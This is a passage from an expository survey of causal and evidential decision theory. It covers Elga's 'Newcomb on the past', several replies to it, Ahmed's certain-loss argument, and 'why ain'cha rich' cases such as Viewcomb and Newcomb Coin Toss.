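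Elga uses two problems in which an agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and thinks that D, a set of deterministic laws, is more likely true than not. In the bet on the laws, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Elga calls the other problem "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize, M, if H is true, and a small prize, T, if she keeps her hand down.

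| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

In Newcomb on the past, keeping one's hand down causally dominates raising it, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem. So a causal decision theorist will want to keep her hand down in this case and endorse D in the bet on the laws.

To see why no suppositional theory gives both answers, write down the probabilities that such a theory assigns on each supposition:

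| Supposing that she | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and because H must be true if D is true and she raises it. The proof then has three steps:

1. Endorsing D is better only if D is more likely on the supposition that she endorses it than not-D is on the supposition that she denies it. So a must be greater than d + f.
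2. Keeping her hand down is better for every positive M and T only if supposing that she raises her hand doesn't make H more likely. So a + b can't be greater than d.
3. Since b and f can't be negative, step 2 means that a is at most d, and therefore at most d + f. That contradicts step 1.

If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So if a theory keeps H just as likely when we suppose that she keeps her hand down, it has to make D less likely, which makes denying D look attractive.

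According to Elga, we have to give up endorsing D, two-boxing in Newcomb on the past, or suppositional theories. Evidential decision theorists can readily give up two-boxing. Elga, who favours CDT, finds all three claims so appealing that he wishes he didn't have to choose.

One proposal, inspired by Cian Dorr, is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been slightly different. CDT would then recommend Bet 2 to her and advise the scientist to endorse L, but it would also recommend raising one's hand in Newcomb on the past. However, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment constructs a version of Suzie's bet with the same payoffs, in which P is the proposition that yesterday's *actual* state, together with whatever the laws are, determines that she lowers her hand. If her choice would never change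 the laws, it can't change whether P is true, so the revised theory recommends Bet 1, and she is certain to lose a dollar.

### Fusco's reply

Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects this assumption and hopes to keep the rest. She argues that the prizes on offer can change how confident an agent is about what she will do, and therefore how confident she is about the laws and the past.

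In her main example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected her to go. The woman starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Staying then has a U of $7.50 and going has a U of $3.75, and staying looks better still as she becomes surer of it. Suppose instead that she faces a Newcomb problem in which the predictor paid $20 into the woman's bank account if she expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. CDT recommends going, and the woman ends up sure that she will go. She therefore acts on different probabilities in the two problems, although she started with the same ones.

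In the same way, Fusco thinks, Elga's agent can become confident that she will raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past. No single set of probabilities supports both choices, but she never has to use the same set for both. If she faced both bets at once, their prizes would combine into a new problem. If the prize for being right about D were larger than T, keeping her hand down would no longer dominate, so CDT wouldn't be committed to it.

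Changing the probabilities doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose the agent holds the distant past fixed in the bet on the laws. H is then equally likely on either supposition, so a + b = d. This means a can't be greater than d + f, whatever her probabilities are and however sure she becomes that she will raise her hand, so endorsing D never looks better than denying it. To get the intuitive answers, she has to hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past fixed in the other. Elga discusses theories that do this and notes that they would need a rule for when to hold each fixed, which is hardest to supply for problems that combine the two bets.

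Fusco says that her view doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. That is true of her New Jersey cases, where the prizes depend only on what the predictor expected. But in the bet on the laws, the prize depends on whether D is true, so the agent needs a view about whether D would still have been true if she had denied it to work out what she would win by denying it.

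### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) think CDT goes wrong by considering outcomes that the chooser knows the laws rule out. In their example, Simone, who is convinced of determinism, can accept or refuse a bet on H, which is now a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. Accepting wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't accept, so she can't win the car.

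On her initial probabilities, accepting has a U of about $9,900. Further deliberation helps her very little, though a causal decision theorist might hope otherwise. As she comes to expect that she will accept, she becomes less confident in H and accepting looks worse. But if H is true exactly when she refuses, accepting has a higher U than refusing until she is about 99.9% sure that she will accept, at which point the two are equal.

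Sandgren and Williamson propose Selective Causal Decision Theory. The chooser first sets aside any combination of an option and a circumstance that she knows would violate the laws of nature. For each option, she then rescales her probabilities for the remaining circumstances so that they add to one, and calculates U as usual. Simone can then only lose $10 or walk away, so she refuses. Suzie can only lose $1 on Bet 1 or win $1 on Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem the chooser has nothing to set aside, so she takes both boxes.

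This gives up two-boxing in Newcomb on the past and is meant to keep it everywhere else, but it isn't clear that it can. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. For example, a chooser might know that the laws guarantee that the predictor is right. Finding the million after taking both boxes would then violate the laws, and the theory seems to require her to ignore that outcome and take one box.

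It is also unclear how sure a chooser must be that a possibility would break the laws before she may ignore it. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P determines that she takes Bet 2, and 99% sure that its falsity determines that she takes Bet 1. If she may ignore only what she is certain would break the laws, she should switch to Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should stay with Bet 2, but the theory then needs a confidence threshold. Sandgren and Williamson also consider letting her ignore whatever she knows would break the laws, and they leave the question open.

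Some causal decision theorists would say that Suzie isn't making a decision. Sobel thought that someone who believes the laws rule out one of her options can't consistently regard both as open. Joyce allows that people in a deterministic world can decide whether to take an umbrella, since what matters to them is whether it rains. But when each circumstance on which the payoff depends entails a particular act, he thinks the agent is discovering what she will do, not choosing it. Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that caring about the truth of P should turn a choice into a discovery. They also describe a case with three options in which the laws rule out only one of them in each circumstance. One option pays $100 in the circumstance where the laws prevent the agent from taking it, and nothing otherwise. Everyone should agree that she has a choice, since two options always remain open. But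 if she is confident enough that she is in the circumstance where that option pays $100, CDT recommends it, even though she can't win by taking it.

For the bet on the laws, Williamson and Sandgren suggest letting counterfactuals describe *impossible* worlds, rather than using Selective CDT. In these worlds, the past and the laws are just as they are, and the scientist nevertheless does something they rule out. L then stays true whatever we suppose she does, so endorsing it has a U equal to her probability for L. This avoids Elga's proof, because the zeros in his table apply only to possible worlds. The drawback is that the theory of rational choice then relies on situations that couldn't exist.

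### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment agrees with causal decision theorists that one should hold fixed whatever one's decision doesn't affect, which he takes to include both the past and the laws. He avoids the resulting contradiction by evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. To evaluate Bet 1, Suzie assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take it. Since she believes in determinism, she concludes that they make her take it, so P is false and she loses $1. To evaluate Bet 2, she assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take that bet instead, so P is true and she wins $1.

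Kment shows that this amounts to a mixture of EDT and CDT. An agent should maximise V if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and U if she is certain that they don't. If she is uncertain, she should maximise a weighted average of the two, where the weight on V for each option is the probability that those facts determine her choice given that they allow that option.

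So Kment's theory also gives up two-boxing, both in Newcomb on the past and in many ordinary Newcomb problems. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whether or not anything determines the choice, and the weights are the same for both options. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by $799,000 according to V and worse by $1,000 according to U, so the chooser should take one box if the weight on V is more than 1 in 800. Few people can be so sure that nothing determines their choices that their weight on V falls below this. The theory keeps the causal idea of holding unaffected facts fixed, but it implies that with these prizes nearly everyone should follow EDT's advice.

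It doesn't always support endorsing D either. Kment imagines three possibilities, none of which the agent can affect:

| | Probability | Are the deterministic laws true? | What the past and the laws allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | Only denying them |
| B | 10% | Yes | Only endorsing them |
| C | 30% | No | Either |

She is 70% confident that the laws are true. But endorsing them is compatible only with B and C, and given that one of those holds, the laws have a 1 in 4 chance of being true. Denying them is compatible only with A and C, and given that one of those holds, the denial has a 1 in 3 chance of being correct. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny laws that she thinks are probably true. He finds this plausible on reflection, because if A rules out endorsing the laws, it gives her no reason to endorse them. Others may think that this result brings back the problem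 his theory was meant to solve.

### Whether the certain-loss premise begs the question

Ahmed thinks it is obvious that Suzie should take Bet 2. He reports in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, agrees, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. If so, people can find the premise convincing without first accepting EDT. But the poll was informal, and Schwarz leans the other way. Sandgren and Williamson mention "die-hard" causal decision theorists who would accept Simone's bet.

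The premise relies on a particular meaning of "certain to lose". Suzie is certain that she *will* lose if she takes Bet 1. But before she decides, she isn't certain that she *would* lose if she took it, because she would win $10 if P is true. A causal decision theorist can accept that one should avoid a bet that would lose whatever the circumstances, but deny that Bet 1 is such a bet.

Suzie's loss of money also matters less than it seems. Suppose someone gives her $10 before she chooses. She now ends up with $9 if she takes Bet 1 and $11 if she takes Bet 2, so she gains money overall either way. She then faces exactly the same choice as someone in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the transparent box holds $9 and the opaque box holds $11 only if the predictor expected one-boxing. If her utility is linear in dollars, an unconditional gift shouldn't change which bet is rational.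 So the premise that rules out Bet 1 also rules out taking both boxes from a perfect predictor, and someone who already defends taking both boxes has no new reason to change their mind.

Ahmed has a further argument that is harder for the causal decision theorist to answer. In every situation that is relevant under CDT, Bet 1 wins only if the laws of nature fail, and Bet 2 loses only if they fail. Bet 1 is therefore like a bet that someone will violate the laws in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that nobody will. A two-boxer could object to this redescription, just as she objects to dividing Newcomb's problem into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". But this objection requires that whether the laws hold depends on what Suzie does. Lewis's account of counterfactuals does imply that the laws would have been different if Suzie had acted differently, but it is hard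 to treat this as a reason for her to act differently.

This argument works against someone who two-boxes only when the predictor might be wrong, and it should worry other two-boxers too. But it doesn't support EDT's other recommendations, because someone can refuse a sure loss and still reject V when the results are uncertain, as Sandgren and Williamson do.

A bookmaker would also find it hard to profit from the premise. Ahmed says that a bookie could be sure of taking a dollar from anyone who chooses Bet 1, as often as he liked, but this works only because Suzie has to bet. If she could refuse both bets and expected to, she would think that P was false, so Bet 1 would have a U of −$1 and CDT would recommend refusing. More generally, if refusing always pays nothing, an option that causally dominates refusing must make a profit in every circumstance, so it can't be a certain loss. Simone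 can refuse for free, and CDT pushes her towards a bet that she is sure to lose, but accepting doesn't dominate refusing in her case. The objection that a causally dominant option is certain to lose money therefore applies only when the chooser can't refuse for free.

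## Cases in which the evidential policy pays less

If foreseeable returns decide which policies are rational, EDT has to pass the same test as CDT. According to Wells, David Lewis looked for a problem that would leave evidentialists poorer and concluded that there couldn't be one. A two-boxer knows, as she chooses, that the predictor has richly rewarded people who choose the other way. An evidentialist can't be in that position, because if she knew that people who choose the other way are rich, choosing that way would have the higher V and EDT would recommend it.

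This holds for a single choice on fixed evidence, but philosophers have since described problems in which a follower of EDT learns something before she chooses, or pays not to learn it, and ends up poorer on average.

### The charge of managing the news

Lewis also complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) quotes his view that it "commends the ostrich as rational". An ostrich that buries its head no longer sees the danger but is no safer. V measures how good the news of an act would be, so someone who maximises V may choose an act for the news it brings, even if the act does nothing to make the news true. Lewis thought that one-boxers do this when they give up $1,000 for a sign that the opaque box is full.

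One-boxers can reject this description because they want the million, not just the belief that they have it. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it told people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that everything is fantastic.

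Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right to criticise EDT, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer to that problem, and some other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to news. A critic needs a case in which managing the news is more clearly a mistake, ideally one in which it leaves people worse off.

### Bets on a baseball game

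Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, offered such a case. Mary is going to bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she has to take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If she knows nothing else, the averages are:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

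Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

EDT and CDT both recommend betting on the Yankees. Now suppose that, before each bet, a perfect predictor of Mary's bets and of the games tells her whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, she would gain $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she would lose $2 on the Yankees and only $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox have the higher evidential expected utility either way, so if she follows EDT she bets on them every time and loses an average of $0.70 a game. Arntzenius says that a causal decision theorist, who still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after hearing the announcement, will bet on them and gain an average of $0.70 a game.

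| | Bets on the Yankees | Bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Hears that she will win | Gains $1 (90% of games) | Gains $2 (10% of games) |
| Hears that she will lose | Loses $2 (10% of games) | Loses $1 (90% of games) |
| Average | $0.70 | −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bettor does $1 better in each row but worse on average, because she usually hears that she will lose, much as two-boxers usually find the opaque box empty. So the evidentialist, rather than the causalist, now has to explain why the average doesn't matter.

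Ahmed and Price criticised the argument at length. Isaacs and Levinstein pick out two of their points: that it is odd to have predictions about whether a bet will win, and that it is odd for the argument to apply only to long-run tendencies.

The first objection matters because the announcement, unlike an ordinary tip about the game, reveals who will win when combined with Mary's choice. If Mary has heard that she will lose, she is certain to lose $2 by betting on the Yankees, when she could be certain of losing only $1. This is much like the choice that Ahmed holds against CDT in Suzie's case, so it is awkward for a causal decision theorist to win the long-run comparison by making it.

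Wells explains why the long-run comparison doesn't show that EDT recommends the foreseeably worse bet, and credits the objection to Ahmed and Price, among others. Mary expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse only before she hears the announcement, when EDT doesn't yet recommend them. Once she has heard it, EDT recommends them, and she expects them to do better. The comparison combines her earlier forecast with EDT's later advice.

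This reply relies on Ahmed's restriction to what the chooser can foresee when she chooses, which Schwarz thinks begs the question. He also points out that if many people faced these bets, we would see followers of CDT consistently doing better, just as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

However, it isn't clear that followers of CDT would do better. Arntzenius assumes in a note that the causal bettor has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Wells drops this assumption and supposes that Casey, who follows CDT and knows it, is told that the next bet will lose. The Yankees will then win only if Casey bets on the Red Sox. Betting on the Yankees has the higher U only if Casey is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, and therefore less than one-third confident of betting on them. But if Casey thinks that CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, Casey will expect to do so. CDT's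 recommendation is therefore unstable, as in Death in Damascus.

If Casey hears that the next bet will win, the better choice depends on how confident Casey is of betting on the Yankees. Casey should bet on the Yankees if that confidence is above two-thirds, and on the Red Sox if it is below. So a bettor earns the $0.70 average by ignoring what his own choice would tell him about the game, which CDT doesn't require him to do. Wells adds a version in which the bettor can pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. Casey and Eva, who follows EDT, both pay it and then bet on the Yankees every time, so neither ends up richer than the other.

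### Paying not to look

People don't usually expect free information to leave them worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence is free or nearly free. Followers of EDT sometimes turn down such evidence, and not only in cases with announcements about bets.

In a problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the chooser can look inside the opaque box before deciding. She has to pay a fee to decide without looking. The predictor forecast only whether she would take one box or two.

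Casey looks and then takes both boxes. Eva would also take both if she looked, because her choice would then give her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. But she can work this out in advance. With a 90% predictor, the V of taking both boxes is $799,000 lower than that of taking one, so she is willing to pay up to $799,000 not to look.

Arntzenius thinks this kind of change in preferences is irrational. He defends a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If a person expects only to learn something new, how desirable an option is to her now should equal how desirable she expects it to be afterwards, on average. He compares her later self to a friend who has the same values and starting beliefs but knows more. She should follow the friend's advice even if the friend can't tell her what he knows.

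EDT breaks this principle because it uses conditional probabilities. Suppose that a chooser is equally likely to take one box or two, so she gives the million a probability of 0.5. Given one-boxing, the probability of the million is 0.9. After she looks, both probabilities will be 1 or both will be 0, and she thinks each result equally likely. On average, she therefore expects her unconditional probability to stay at 0.5 and her probability given one-boxing to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The average value of V for one-boxing falls as a result, while the average value of U stays the same because U depends on the unconditional probability.

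Wells doesn't think that paying a fortune to remain ignorant, foolish as it seems, supports an argument from riches. If the fee is small, Eva is still much richer on average than Casey. People who look and then take only the opaque box average $900,000 and pay no fee, so they are richer still, but they leave a visible $1,000 behind, like Fred in Gallow's dialogue. In Viewcomb, people with better opportunities again end up richer, whether or not they choose well.

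Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a nearly identical case and also doubt that it is a strong objection. Eva pays to stop her later self from making a choice that she now expects to go badly, not just to avoid bad news, so in her own view she gets something for the fee. Still, it is strange for her to need protection from a later self who has the same values and more information.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

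To build an argument from riches against EDT, Wells needs a case in which the players have equal opportunities and paying to stay ignorant leaves Eva poorer than Casey. He adds a predictor and a light to his Coin Toss, and the game goes like this:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box. If it contains the cheque and she expects the player to take it for free, she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she expects the player to buy it, she turns the light off. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide.
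3. The player either looks at the light, which costs nothing, or pays $2,000 to go on without looking.
4. The player buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. When Eva sees the light on, she reasons that if she buys the box, the predictor expected her to buy it. In that case the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that instead. The light then comes on whenever the box holds the cheque and half the time when it holds the invoice, so the chance of the cheque is two-thirds. Taking the box for free therefore has an expected value of about $2,667, and EDT recommends buying.

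If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean that it contains the invoice, since the predictor would have turned the light on for the cheque. Eva would lose $4,000. Buying would leave a one-third chance of the cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667, so EDT again recommends buying.

| | Light on | Light off | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 (25% of the time) | −$3,667 (75% of the time) | −$2,000 |
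| Take it for free | $2,667 (75% of the time) | −$4,000 (25% of the time) | $1,000 |

So Eva will buy the box if she looks at the light, whatever she sees. Before she looks, she thinks this would be a mistake. The distributor's coin is fair, so buyers find the cheque half the time, as everyone else does, and they pay $3,000 for a box they could have had for nothing. Eva expects to lose $2,000 if she looks. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and expects to lose only $1,000, so she pays it.

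Casey takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, because this is $3,000 better whatever the box contains. Casey can foresee this too, so has no reason to pay the fee. Over many rounds, Casey gains an average of $1,000 and Eva loses an average of $1,000.

Eva and Casey both take the box for free, and both find the cheque half the time. The only difference is that Eva pays $2,000 not to see the light. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT gives her bad advice, and he imagines causal decision theorists asking evidentialists, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" The case also avoids the instability that undermined the baseball argument, since CDT recommends taking the box for free whatever Casey believes.

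The predictor can make some mistakes, and Wells gives the calculations for one who is right 99% of the time. Buying has to raise the chance of the cheque by more than 0.3, the ratio of the $3,000 price to the $10,000 difference between cheque and invoice. With these sums of money, that requires a predictor who is right about 97% of the time. Eva could do as well as Casey if she could bind herself to skip the fee and take the box for free, but she can't do this in the game.

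Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities in Wells's example. He argues that the example could yield four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also offers a case of his own in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

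The main idea of the reply, as Weatherson describes it, is that Eva and Casey have different evidence about what will happen after they decide whether to pay the fee, and this evidence bears on that decision. Eva knows that she will follow EDT afterwards, while Casey expects to follow CDT. A causal decision theorist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second choice would pay too, and an evidentialist who expected to become a causal decision theorist would keep her money. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed and say that Eva and Casey don't really face the same decision problem.

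Weatherson answers that players who know their own theory also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty, and the one-boxer thinks it is full. If it is unfair to compare people with different beliefs about what they will do, then it was also unfair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers.

A defender of EDT could say that the difference in Newcomb's problem comes from the choice we are assessing, while Eva and Casey differ over a later choice. But this only moves the fault to the later choice. If Eva is right to pay because she would otherwise buy the box, we should ask whether she would be right to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer similarly pays $0.20 on Monday to prevent a purchase that CDT would recommend on Tuesday. Someone who counts his payment against CDT should be willing to count Eva's against EDT.

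Eva changes her mind about the purchase because she sees the light, whereas the buyer changes his without learning anything, so her change of mind is a little easier to defend. But she knows that she would change her mind in the same way whether the light was on or off, so it is hard to see how she could learn anything from the light about whether to buy the box.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson offers another game, which doesn't depend on different expectations about a later choice. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then publicly says "Up" or "Down". A predictor who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. She cares only about guessing correctly. Before the toss, she also forecast the player's whole plan, meaning what he would say if the coin landed heads and what he would say if it landed tails, and she is almost always right. The player's payoffs, in units of utility,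 are:

| Coin | Player says | She guesses heads | She guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, the player should say Up according to every theory, since he gets at least 40 that way and nothing otherwise. The predictor knows this. The theories differ only on what he should say if the coin lands tails.

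Suppose she expected him to say Up in that case too. If he does, she learns nothing about the coin, so she tosses a coin of her own to make her guess. He then gets 40 or 28, an average of 34. If he says Down instead, she also tosses a coin, and he gets 0 or 44, an average of 22.

Suppose instead that she expected him to say Down if the coin landed tails. If he says Up, she wrongly infers that it landed heads and he gets 40. If he says Down, she correctly guesses tails and he gets 44. So once he has seen tails, his choice looks like this:

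| | She expected Up | She expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

The predictor is almost certain to have predicted correctly, so V is about 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and EDT recommends Down. Gallow's theory recommends Up, because Up does 12 better than Down if she predicted Up, while Down does only 4 better than Up if she predicted Down.

Over the whole game, however, a follower of EDT gets less on average than a follower of Gallow's theory. The follower of EDT reveals how the coin landed whatever he says. He gets 40 if it lands heads and 44 if it lands tails, for an average of 42. The follower of Gallow's theory always says Up, so the predictor has to guess at random. This follower is equally likely to get 40, 400, 40 or 28, for an average of 127.

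Weatherson notes that one causal theory, that of Arntzenius and Gustafsson, agrees with EDT in this game, so its followers also say Down and average only 42. Other causal theories permit either answer, or make it depend on what the player first expects to say. The game therefore compares EDT with only one group of causal theories.

Evidentialists do badly in this game because they almost never win the 400, which a player can win only if the coin lands heads. If he says Down whenever it lands tails, the predictor can infer heads from Up. But when he decides whether to say Down, he has already seen tails, and neither EDT nor Gallow's theory gives any weight to what he might have won if the coin had landed heads.

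Changing that one payoff can therefore reverse the ranking without changing either theory's advice. If we replace 400 with x, followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + x)/4, while followers of EDT still average 42. The two averages are equal when x is 60. If x is 40, for example, followers of Gallow's theory average only 37. The advice stays the same because Up is still the better choice after heads and x does not affect the choice after tails.

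Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use arguments from riches, not that EDT is false or that Gallow's theory is true. We can use average riches to judge which theory someone would have done best to adopt at the start. But under both EDT and CDT, the value of a choice depends on what can still happen from that point on, so it would be strange to decide between them by a payoff that is no longer possible when they disagree. Weatherson leaves open whether people who reject this forward-looking way of judging choices can use such arguments.

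Weatherson also thinks the complaint about different evidence does not apply to his example. Everyone who sees tails believes that they would have said Up after heads and that the predictor would have foreseen this. Their evidence may still differ in other relevant ways, since a player who knows he follows EDT will expect the predictor to have predicted Down after tails, while a follower of Gallow's theory will expect her to have predicted Up. But players' expectations about the prediction differ in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

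A better reply for the evidentialist is to compare only people who have seen tails. Among them, those who say Down average 44 and those who say Up average 34, so EDT doesn't recommend the foreseeably worse option at the time of choice. The same reply works for the baseball bets if we compare only people who have heard the same announcement. Such comparisons will always favour EDT, because V is the average return one should expect given one's evidence. So a defender of EDT can keep an argument from riches by always comparing people who have the same evidence when they choose.

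### Paying to see a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case where that comparison itself gives a strange result. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, he goes through two rounds with a coloured light. In each round, the light has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green if the coin landed tails, and the reverse if it landed heads.

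Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round will also show red. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, so he doesn't know which round he is in. He is certain, however, that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

Paying can't change how the coin landed, so CDT recommends keeping the dollar. To see why EDT recommends paying, consider 1,000 prisoners who never pay and 1,000 who always pay. The coin lands tails for 500 prisoners in each group.

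| | Prisoners whom the kidnappers will torture | Times those prisoners see red | Times the other prisoners see red | Share of red lights that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Always pay | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 red lights, 45 for each half of the group. Half of these come before a release, compared with only 10% of the other red lights, so paying makes a red light weaker evidence of torture. If John keeps his dollar, he should be 90% confident that the kidnappers will torture him, but if he pays, he should be about 86.7% confident. He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so paying has the higher V.

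Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts migraines and warns people the day before. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random. These make each warning less worrying but don't prevent any migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings, but a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John is in the same position when he sees red. Paying now is evidence that he also pays in the other round, and therefore that the red light may be a false warning he bought earlier.

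The percentages depend on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers think that he learns only that he sees red at least once. In each group, 590 of the 1,000 prisoners see red at least once, and the kidnappers will torture 495 of those. On this view, the chance of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein report that most philosophers reject this view, but they also avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that every major theory gives the probabilities of 90% and 86.7%. For readers who think that losing one's memory is a failure of rationality, they replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to make the same choice.

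EDT has fewer defences here than in the earlier cases. Unlike in Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, the payment doesn't protect John from a bad choice later. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because what matters is whether he pays each time he sees red, and noticing an inclination to pay doesn't replace that evidence. A requirement to choose only ratifiable options might change EDT's advice, but Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of such requirements because they sometimes rule out every option.

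They then turn the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. The kidnappers torture as many payers as non-payers, and the payers are also poorer. Everyone can foresee this, so by the reasoning Ahmed and Price use against CDT, EDT recommends the worse option. Unequal opportunities can't explain why payers do worse, since a fair coin decides each prisoner's fate.

A defender of EDT could again compare only people with the same evidence. In the group that pays, a smaller share of the red lights that prisoners see precede torture. But the payers improve that figure only by arranging to see more red lights, and none of them escapes torture as a result. If a measure of success counts this as doing better, it is hard to accept as a measure of how well people get what they want. An evidentialist can still hold that John should pay because paying has the higher V, but she can't defend maximising V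 here by pointing to how well the people who do it fare.

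## Choosing a policy before the prediction is made

Some of the people in these cases lose money because they expect to choose badly later. Eva pays not to see the light in Newcomb Coin Toss, and the buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays to cancel a sale. Each would do better with a good plan that they couldn't abandon. Some philosophers therefore think we should judge whole policies instead of single acts. If they are right, a causal decision theorist may have a reason to take one box.

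### Before and after the prediction

Suppose that Casey hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines anyone. Casey can take one of two pills. One makes people take only the opaque box when the time comes, and the other makes them take both. The predictor can detect the effects of the pills, and she is right 90% of the time whichever one Casey takes. The choice of pill therefore influences her forecast, so CDT takes that influence into account:

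U(one-boxing pill) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

U(two-boxing pill) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

V gives these figures for the two acts in the ordinary problem. CDT and EDT agree about the pills, and Casey should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the first one. But if Casey takes no pill and the predictor has already filled the boxes, CDT recommends taking both boxes.

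According to Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, James Joyce thinks it is rational to become a one-boxer if one expects to face Newcomb's problem, and also rational to take both boxes once one is facing it.

However, choosing early helps only if the predictor hasn't yet gathered her evidence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who relies on the chooser's DNA at birth. A pill taken after birth can't change that evidence, so CDT recommends the two-boxing pill.

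| When Casey chooses | What the predictor relies on | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she examines Casey | Casey's state at the examination | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| After she fills the boxes | Casey's state at the examination | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| At any time after birth | Casey's DNA at birth | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

Here q is Casey's probability that the opaque box is or will be full. In the last row, EDT still favours the one-boxing pill if Casey's choice of pill is good evidence about the DNA. So the two theories can disagree about policies as well as acts. If the predictor uses both DNA and later evidence, CDT favours the one-boxing pill when taking it would raise the chance of the million by more than 0.001.

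### Whether a good plan gives a reason to carry it out

On Joyce's view, Casey should want to become someone who will later choose irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if a disposition is worth having, acting on it is rational. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes Gauthier's 1986 proposal that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, *resolute choice*. A resolute person picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even if another act would look better on its own. Greene quotes McClennen describing his project as defending rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability".

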